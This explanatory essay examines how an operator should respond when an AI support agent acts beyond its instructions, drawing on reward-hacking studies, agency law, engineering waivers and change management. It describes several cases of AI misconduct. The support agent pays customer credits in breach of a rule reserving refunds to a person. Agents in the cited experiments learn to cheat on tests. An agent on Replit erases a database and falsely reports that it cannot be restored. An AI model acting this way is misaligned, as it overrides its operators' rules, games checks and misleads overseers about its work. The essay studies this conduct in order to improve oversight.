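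- Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the original work on open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models learned to cheat consistently but became misaligned only sometimes, and permissive prompts gave no clear benefit. That test used a single run for each of six prompts.
- Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that models trained with such prompts could pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when a later prompt resembled the training one, even if it had the opposite meaning. The effect was smaller when the models learned from their own answers.
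- According to Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, any fixed prompt during training can tie what a model learns to that prompt, so part of the benefit may have nothing to do with permission.

Permission seems to have an effect of its own. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong permissive prompts cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2% or 0.3%, and prompts that requested the behavior worked better than placebo prompts.

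### Authorizing a habit or rewarding it against the rules

These results may be a reason to change the support agent's instructions rather than keep praising the credits. Suppose the supervisor marks each correct credit as good work, and a developer trains on those marks while the instructions still require a person to approve refunds. Each example then rewards both paying a correct credit and ignoring an instruction. If the head of support first authorizes credits of up to five dollars, the same examples reward only paying the credit.

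This inference goes from cheating to much milder behavior. A model would plausibly treat gaming a test as dishonest, since much of its training data describes it that way. Refunding a customer four dollars isn't usually described as dishonest, so rewarding a refund that breaks the rules might teach the model very little about rules in general. The inference also matters only when someone trains on the record, which many operators never do.

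Authorization has its own risk because agents take permissions further than intended. A line such as "the agent may use its judgment on credits" could do more damage than the supervisor saying nothing. The line would need to specify an amount, a purpose and what still requires a person. Tests in *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* showed that coding agents respond to limits like these.

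Where the permission appears may also matter. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, it helped when it was in the task prompt, but not when it was a belief the model had picked up earlier. By analogy, a company handbook that welcomes initiative might be a poor substitute for a line in the agent's instructions, but nobody has tested that.

The company can also disallow the credits and stop rewarding the agent for paying them. When Jose and Stastny closed the loopholes in their problems, the models couldn't learn to cheat and misalignment didn't rise. If the head of support doesn't want the agent to pay credits, blocking the function is better than praising the agent or rewriting its job to match what it did.

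### An experiment on useful initiative

The main difference between Vaid's agents and one that merges duplicate tickets is that Vaid's were breaking an explicit rule, usually after the researcher had planted the first cheat. They also had a strong reason to copy, since no honest solution could pass. The ticket agent has no such pressure, so the habit might spread less. But nothing forbids the merge, so a model that refuses to copy a cheat might readily copy a merge. It is hard to guess which effect is larger.

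An experiment could settle this with fairly little effort, because Lim and Neo have already shown how to continue a real session from a chosen point and score only what the agent does afterwards. Researchers could collect sessions in which an agent did something harmless and useful that nobody requested, then randomly vary the operator's response: no comment, "thanks", "fine this once, but ask next time", a written change to the agent's instructions that includes a limit, or a request to undo the action.

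Each session would then give the agent a chance to repeat the same extra, try a neighboring one, and do something the instructions clearly forbid. If Premise 5 is right, thanks will increase the neighboring actions as well as the repeats. If thanks increase only the repeats, agents are learning what the operator wants without taking the thanks as broader permission, which would support the rival view. The researchers should also run a second session that starts from the agent's notes, because Vaid's results and those of Liang and colleagues suggest different outcomes in that case.

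An experiment would need about 350 sessions per message, or about 1,750 in total, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40%. That is far fewer than Vaid ran. An operator could try a smaller version by replaying its own agent's logs in a test system, with and without the supervisor's approvals, and counting how often the agent pays a credit.

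## Approving afterwards in law, engineering and change management

Lawyers, engineers and IT departments dealt with unauthorized actions long before AI agents existed. In all three fields, someone can accept an action after the fact without changing the rule for next time. The shift supervisor let merges, closures and credits stand without saying whether any of them had become part of the agent's job.

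### Ratifying an unauthorized act

In agency law, an agent is a person who acts for a principal. If the agent acts without authority, the principal can adopt the act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. Under the Restatement of Agency, a widely used summary of American law, the act then takes effect "as if done by an agent acting with actual authority", according to the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*.

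It is fairly hard to ratify something by accident. DeMott, who oversaw the drafting of the current Restatement, explains in *Ratification* that the principal must know all the material facts and make clear which conduct the approval covers, so open-ended approval has no effect. DeMott gives the example of a Colorado lawyer who settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the check and disappeared. The client then claimed and received $25,000 from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The insurer on the other side argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this money. The court refused to assume so without looking further into the facts, because the client's paperwork with the fund did not mention approving the settlement.

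The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification* requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" by someone who knows about all the relevant events. The supervisor's approval of the small credits would probably fail that test, because the supervisor had looked at a few credits, may not have known how many there were, and doesn't seem to have had the refund instruction in mind. Under the Guam Code Annotated's *18 GCA § 20211*, a principal who ratified something with imperfect knowledge of the material facts may take the ratification back.

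Ratification also gives the principal the benefit of hindsight. DeMott compares it to a financial option, because the principal can wait to see whether a deal turns out well before deciding whether to be bound by it. Meanwhile the other party may have turned down better offers. Legal systems limit this advantage in different ways:

- In the United States, the other party may withdraw before the principal ratifies.
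- In Germany, the other party may demand an answer, and two weeks of silence count as a refusal.
- In Belgium, there is no deadline, and a long silence counts as implied ratification.

An operator who lets an agent experiment and approves whatever works has much the same option, and customers bear part of the risk. The German default seems better suited to agents than the Belgian one, because when nobody objects to a logged action, it is usually because nobody looked at it.

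Most legal systems also don't let a principal keep a deal while disowning how the agent got it. A principal who ratifies a contract that the agent won by lying becomes responsible for the lie. This limits the advice to approve a result without approving the method. That advice is easier to follow when nobody else is affected, as with Peter Steinberger's voice message. A company whose agent had sent a customer's voicemail to an outside service couldn't tell the customer that it approved the answer but wasn't responsible for the transcription.

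### How acquiescence creates authority

Each ratification covers a past act, but a series of them can affect what the agent may do next. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to take the action. Whether the agent's understanding was reasonable depends partly on whether the principal knew of similar earlier acts and acquiesced in them, according to an official comment on the Restatement's next section, which DeMott cites.

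Suppose the support agent were a human clerk who had merged tickets for months while the manager watched and said nothing. The clerk could reasonably conclude that merging was allowed, and under American law would then have actual authority to merge more tickets, even though nobody had changed the job description. This is the process the erosion argument describes, in which scope grows through acceptance while the written record stays the same.

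Authority can grow this way only if the principal knew about the earlier acts and they resemble the new one. Months of tolerated merging wouldn't give the clerk authority to pay customers, especially when a written instruction reserves that decision for someone else. The supervisor's comparisons, from merging to closing to paying, would probably fail if a lawyer asked whether the acts were really similar.

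Customers can form expectations too. A person has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that the person may act for the principal. This authority doesn't automatically end when the principal withdraws the person's actual authority. If a company tells a clerk to stop giving automatic credits, regular customers might still expect them, so the company might have to tell the customers as well.

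### Applying agency law to AI agents

Strictly speaking, none of this covers AI agents. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it, and one of its comments treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If the support agent is only an instrument, a credit it pays may count as the company's own act from the start, so there would be nothing to ratify. Refusing approval would then matter only inside the company and would not protect it against customers' claims.

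Some lawyers use the doctrine anyway. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, consider shopping agents that make mistakes, such as buying 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have enacted, customers can reverse an erroneous automated transaction if the system gave them no way to prevent or correct the error. Companies can't contract out of this rule. Stern and Greenwood therefore advise companies to let customers review a purchase before it becomes final, because a customer who had the chance to correct an error and didn't has "arguably" adopted the transaction.

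The word "arguably" matters there because people can have a chance to look without learning the facts. DeMott allows that a principal's silence can sometimes amount to consent, for instance when the principal keeps the benefits or when past dealings make silence meaningful. But she treats knowledge as essential, and people who click through dozens of similar screens may know very little about what they accepted. Stern and Greenwood describe the law on such errors as largely untested.

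Herbosch (2025) starts from product and negligence law instead, arguing in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI agents mostly resemble traditional products, so existing liability rules need only targeted refinements. Under that approach, the operator's later approval would matter less than whether the developer and the operator had taken enough care beforehand. It is too early to say which approach courts will favor. For an operator, agency law is more useful as a source of well-tested questions to ask before approving an action: what exactly did the agent do, what do I know about it, and am I accepting this act or all acts like it?

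### Permits, waivers and changed requirements

Engineers routinely ask the last of those questions, because factories often make parts that don't quite match the drawings. Scrapping every such part would be wasteful, but changing the drawings to fit would be worse. Engineers therefore have formal ways to accept a part without changing its drawing.

Terms for these approvals are used inconsistently. In the international quality standard ISO 9000, a deviation permit is permission, given before the product is made, to depart from a requirement (European Union Agency for Railways, *Deviation permit*). A concession is permission to use a product that already fails to conform (European Union Agency for Railways, *Concession*). Both normally cover a limited quantity or period and a specific use. These definitions come from ISO (2015), an edition that ISO withdrew in May 2026.

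In the US military, "deviation" covers permission given before, during or after manufacture. NASA has used "deviation" for permission given before the requirement comes under formal control and "waiver" for permission given after, regardless of when the departure happens. An operator who borrows a form from one of these organizations should check how that organization defines the terms.

The terms vary more than the idea behind them. According to the Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-61A*, a handbook on managing the design of military equipment, a deviation is a specific written authorization for a set number of units or a set period. It doesn't change the design document, whereas an engineering change does. A supervisor who accepts 50 merges, or all merges until the end of March, has granted something like a deviation, while adding merging to the agent's instructions is an engineering change.

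These organizations also require records. NASA's *APR 8735.2*, a procedure at its Ames research center, requires anyone requesting a deviation or waiver to identify the specific requirement, say where it is documented and justify the request. The agency's rules for research grants, in *Section 1800.6*, require a full description of the deviation, the circumstances in which it will apply and its intended effect.

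Of all the items on the form, naming the requirement might have helped the supervisor most. To fill it in for the credits, the supervisor would have had to copy out the instruction that a person approves refunds, which would have made it hard to describe the credits as a slightly quicker way of closing tickets. For merging, the supervisor would have found no instruction to copy. That would also have been useful, because it would have shown that the company had never considered merging and that someone had to decide about it for the first time.

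Recording a waiver needn't take long. SETP's flight-test procedure, *Deviation Preparation Procedures*, lets the lead engineer write up a departure from the test plan on the spot, because a full revision of the plan for every correction would be slow and expensive.

Waivers can also turn into precedents. NASA's *Is the Review Process Different for Agreements with Deviations?* tells staff who draft agreements to search a database of departures that headquarters has already approved. If they find one for the clause they want to change, they can cite it instead of making a new request. This is the shifting baseline from the erosion argument, but NASA adopted it deliberately to save time. Reusing approvals is probably safe enough for contract wording, because the same clause means roughly the same thing each time and readers can use the citation to trace the original decision. Reusing a precedent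 for an agent's behavior is riskier because the model, tools or customers may have changed since the approval.

### Standard, normal and emergency changes

IT departments have to approve many more changes than aircraft builders do, so they sort them by risk. Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a university's guide based on the ITIL 4 framework for running IT services, distinguishes three types:

| Type | What it covers | Who approves it, and when |
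|---|---|---|
| Standard | Routine, low-risk work with a documented procedure | Someone approves the whole type in advance |
| Normal | Anything that needs its own assessment | A designated person or group approves it beforehand, with more scrutiny for higher risk |
| Emergency | Urgent work, such as repairing a major outage or closing a security hole | Someone approves it through a faster process |

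Staff must document an emergency change and fully review it afterwards. UT Austin's course slides on agent authorization recommend a similar review for "break-glass" access, the special permission people use when the ordinary route is too slow, along with stronger proof of identity and more logging.

An emergency change, like an agent's unplanned behavior, gets its full review after the action, but in an emergency a person has decided that waiting would be worse than skipping some of the checks. Merging duplicate tickets wasn't urgent, and nobody had decided to skip the checks. Under ITIL, the first merge would be an unauthorized change, and Metro State lists a high volume of those as a sign of poor change management. People also use the emergency route for changes that aren't emergencies. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, found that some firms labeled almost 20% of their changes as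 emergencies, although emergencies made up only 3% to 5% of changes overall.

Once the company has assessed merging, the standard change is probably the most useful category for it. Someone would approve merging as a type of change, with a written procedure, and the agent could then merge tickets without asking each time. The supervisor had informally treated merges as standard changes from the first week, but without the assessment or the procedure.

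NIST (2021), in its guide to managing the configuration of computer systems, adds that people shouldn't approve their own requests. At least one authorized person independent of the requester should examine each change, and the organization should record the decision and the reasons. For a small, low-impact system, the board may have only two members. An AI agent doesn't file requests, so it isn't obvious who the requester is. The shift supervisor comes closest, because a shorter ticket queue makes the supervisor's day easier, and that is a good reason for the head of support to decide instead.

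### Whether approval boards make changes safer

The available evidence doesn't support sending every new behavior to a committee. For its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* report, DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, surveyed almost 1,000 people who work in or around software. It sorted their teams into four performance groups by how often they released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they restored service after a failure, and what share of their changes failed. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group if an outside board or a senior manager had to approve significant changes.

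That figure is weaker evidence about safety than it seems. Two of the four measures are about speed, and waiting for a board takes time, so some of the association is almost guaranteed. More relevantly, DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It also found support for the idea that slow approval could do harm by leading teams to save up their changes and release them in large batches, which are more likely to fail.

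The study has several limits:

- It is a survey at a single point in time, so it can't show what caused what. As DORA itself notes, organizations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, in which case poor performance would lead to boards.
- Respondents described their own teams, and DORA recruited them through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth. They were probably more familiar than average with the methods DORA recommends.
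- The link between change approval and overall performance passed a weaker statistical test (p < 0.05) than most of the links in the model (p < 0.001).
- One sentence says that heavy approval was "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would mean fewer failures. This is presumably a slip, because the next paragraph reports no such benefit. The book *Accelerate*, from the same research program, also found no correlation, according to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

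The FCA's *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) used firms' records of more than a million changes from 2019. Approval boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. The regulator questioned whether such boards provide much assurance. As with permission prompts, though, a high approval rate by itself is weak evidence of poor review, because good preparation would also produce one.

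| Type of change | Share that led to an incident |
|---|---|
| Major | 3.8% |
| Emergency | 1.5% |
| All changes | 1.6% |

Major changes got the most scrutiny and still went wrong more than twice as often as changes in general. But major changes are more complex and might have failed even more often without review, so this doesn't show that the boards were ineffective. The low failure rate for emergency changes may also be misleading. The FCA points out that an emergency change often addresses an incident that is already open, so staff may not log a new one if the change goes wrong.

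In the same review, firms whose change governance had been in place for more than a year had fewer incidents, and so did firms that released smaller changes more often. Together, the two studies suggest that an operator should keep changes small enough for a reviewer to understand, and should care more about that understanding than about how many people sign. DORA also found that people who had a clear approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be on the best-performing teams. In *Streamlining change approval*, DORA currently advises having colleagues review each change, supported by automated tests, and not treating every change the same way.

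All of this concerns changes that people designed and usually tested before release. An agent's new habit was neither designed nor tested, so a quick look by a colleague provides less assurance than it would for a software update. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, reports that AI improves the throughput of software teams but often reduces stability, which is some reason not to make review too light.

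### Changes authorized in advance

Regulators of medical devices face a similar problem, because developers keep improving AI software after the regulator has cleared it. In the United States, a significant change to a device normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In December 2022, Congress allowed an alternative called a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes in its application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

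The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, which it finalized in December 2024, recommends that a plan contain three parts:

1. A description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results a change must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the protocol deals with the risks.

For example, the maker of software that examines photographs of skin might plan to extend it to new types of camera. It would set a minimum accuracy in advance, and if the software missed that target on one camera, the plan wouldn't cover adding that camera. The changes should also keep the device within its intended use, so a plan doesn't let a manufacturer gradually turn it into a different product.

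The EU's AI Act addresses the question with the term "substantial modification". In the text adopted in 2024, this means a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after such a change. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial. A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties.

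Neither regime is likely to apply to the support agent, but the company could borrow their test of whether an unplanned change also alters the system's purpose. The agent's ticket merging and its payments without approval were both unplanned. Merging tickets arguably left its purpose alone, since it still answered billing questions, but paying out money changed what the agent was for.

Neither system could have authorized the merging in advance, because a plan has to describe the change and nobody at the company had thought of merging. An operator can still approve a kind of behavior in advance without listing every instance. For example, it might decide in the first week that the agent may reorganize tickets in any way that keeps the original text, stays within one customer's account and sends nothing to anyone. Merging would then have been in scope when the agent first tried it. This goes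 beyond the regulatory models, which require specific changes with specific tests, so it is only sensible where mistakes do little harm.

### A procedure for the merged tickets

These practices, together with the experiments on people and agents, suggest a six-step procedure. Nobody seems to have tested it as a whole, and some steps are better supported than others.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
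| 1. Pause or contain the behavior | Inference from experiments on agents |
| 2. Record what happened and which access the agent used | Established practice |
| 3. Ask whether anyone would have approved it beforehand | Inference from experiments on outcome bias |
| 4. Refuse it, waive it until a set date, or test it and change the scope | Established practice |
| 5. Update the record, the instructions and the permissions together | Established practice and some experimental evidence |
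| 6. Periodically compare all accepted changes with the original scope | Inference from accident investigations |

If the supervisor notices the merged tickets in the agent's third week, they could switch off the merge function in the agent's ticket account. A gentler option is containment, in which the agent only proposes merges and an employee confirms them. Either should happen before anyone thanks the agent, because Vaid's experiments suggest that an acceptance is hard to take back. The agents in those experiments were cheating, so the effect may be weaker here, but holding back praise for a week does little harm. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, someone should also check whether it has already written one about merging.

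The supervisor then records how many tickets the agent has merged, when it started merging them, which account and function it used, and what seems to have prompted the merges. These facts should come from the ticket system because, according to UT Austin's slides, an agent's own report isn't evidence. For example, an agent that erased a database on the Replit platform told the user that restoring the data was impossible, but the restore worked. The supervisor records what prompted the merges because a merge the agent decided on by itself deserves a different response from one it made on instructions in a customer's email.

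Next, the head of support decides whether she would have approved merging if someone had proposed it in the first week. It would help if she hadn't yet heard how well merging was going. The supervisor could send her a short description without the results: the agent would combine two open tickets when it judges that they concern the same charge, and the system would keep both originals. Telling her to ignore the results probably wouldn't be enough, because Baron and Hershey found outcome bias even in people who agreed that outcomes shouldn't count. No one has tested whether hiding the results leads to better decisions about agents.

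She might well say yes to tickets from one customer account and no to tickets from others. She would see the results later, when she decided how much testing the agent needed.

At this point, she doesn't know how the agent decides that two tickets match, so it would be too early to change its job. She grants a waiver instead:

> **Requirement:** The agent answers billing questions and drafts refunds. The instructions don't mention merging tickets.
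> **Departure:** Until March 31, the agent may merge two open tickets from the same customer account about the same charge.
> **Access used:** The merge function of its ticket account.
> **Reason:** Customers who write twice have been getting different answers.
> **Conditions:** An employee confirms each merge. The supervisor tests the agent on copies of old tickets by March 15.
> **Decided by:** The head of support, February 9. If she doesn't renew this, merging stops.

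The last line follows the German rule that silence means refusal. UT Austin's slides likewise recommend never treating an operator's unavailability as implied permission for an agent to act. They also limit each approval to one exact action and have it expire after 15 minutes. This works better for releasing students' grades than for handling a stream of duplicate tickets.

The test should include cases that rarely appear in the ordinary log, since a clean record is weak evidence of how the agent will handle conditions it hasn't met. The supervisor could pick pairs in which the second ticket contains a new question, two charges are for the same amount, or one customer disputes a charge that another person on the account accepts. If the agent loses the second question in several of these pairs, the head of support can refuse to allow merging or keep requiring the employee's confirmation.

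If it does well, she changes the scope. She adds a sentence to the instructions that allows merging and states its limits, and she enters the date, the reason and the test results in the scope record. An administrator restores the merge function and, if the ticket system can enforce it, limits merging to a single customer account. They should make these changes on the same day, because permissions and instructions don't update each other. Engineers likewise revise a drawing and the parts made from it together. Some direct evidence supports telling the agent its limits as well as changing its permissions. Coding agents overstepped much less often when their requests stated the limits.

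Refusing a behavior also requires updating the agent. If the head of support rejects the small credits, the company should remove the agent's ability to pay them, strengthen the line about refunds and delete any saved note that contradicts it. An agent that can read the 60 old tickets with credits may still treat them as examples, so removing its ability to pay credits is more dependable than strengthening the line.

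The last step is to review all the approvals together. Every three months, say, someone who granted none of them compares the original two sentences with the full list of accepted changes and current waivers, and asks whether the company would have given an agent this whole job in the first week. The O-ring history suggests why the comparison should be with the original rather than last quarter's list, but not how often to make it. Three months is a guess, and a company whose agent starts doing something new every week would need to review more often.

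### Delay, paperwork and what to skip

The procedure would be impractical for single actions. The US Department of Defense estimates that its *Request for Deviation/Waiver (RFD/RFW)* form takes an average of two hours. At that rate, forms for 400 merges would take 800 hours, while one form each for merging, closing and crediting would take six hours in total. An operator should therefore approve behaviors and use sampling and automated checks for individual actions.

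Pausing the agent also takes up staff time. If it merges 20 pairs of tickets a day and each merge saves three minutes, switching it off for two working weeks gives staff ten more hours of work. Some customers will also get two answers again. With containment, the agent keeps running but an employee confirms each merge. If that takes 30 seconds, the company loses only ten minutes a day and keeps most of the benefit.

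The loss of initiative is harder to estimate. If every useful surprise requires a form, the supervisor may stop reporting them, and the company would then know less about its agent than before. DORA's advice against treating all changes equally applies here. UT Austin's slides sort an agent's actions by their consequences and by whether people can reverse them, and the company could use a version of that scale to decide how much of the procedure to follow.

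| What the action affects | Example | What the company can skip |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the agent only reads | Looks up an order number in an earlier ticket | Steps 1 to 4, unless the data are private |
| The agent's own drafts | Adds a polite opening to refund drafts | The pause and the test. One monthly decision can cover many such habits |
| Shared records that staff can restore | Merges duplicate tickets | The full pause, if someone confirms the merges |
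| Customers or money | Closes tickets, pays credits | Nothing |
| Anything that nobody can restore | Deletes a customer's history | Nothing, and two people should decide |

The exception for private data is there because, as Zhang, Wan and colleagues found, people object to many lookups that change nothing.

The periodic comparison covers every behavior. Low-risk habits are the most likely to add up unnoticed, so each should at least get a line on the list, which takes a minute or two. This is an inference from how scope grows in small steps, and a company with one simple agent might reasonably decide that an annual comparison is enough.

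The scale also depends on who applies it. A busy supervisor could call a four-dollar credit a minor ticket change, which would move it up one row and let the company skip the full pause. The classification should therefore depend on what the action affects, regardless of its size. Paying a customer belongs in the fourth row whether the amount is four dollars or four hundred. If the company finds that too slow for small credits, the head of support can run the full procedure once to authorize credits up to a limit.
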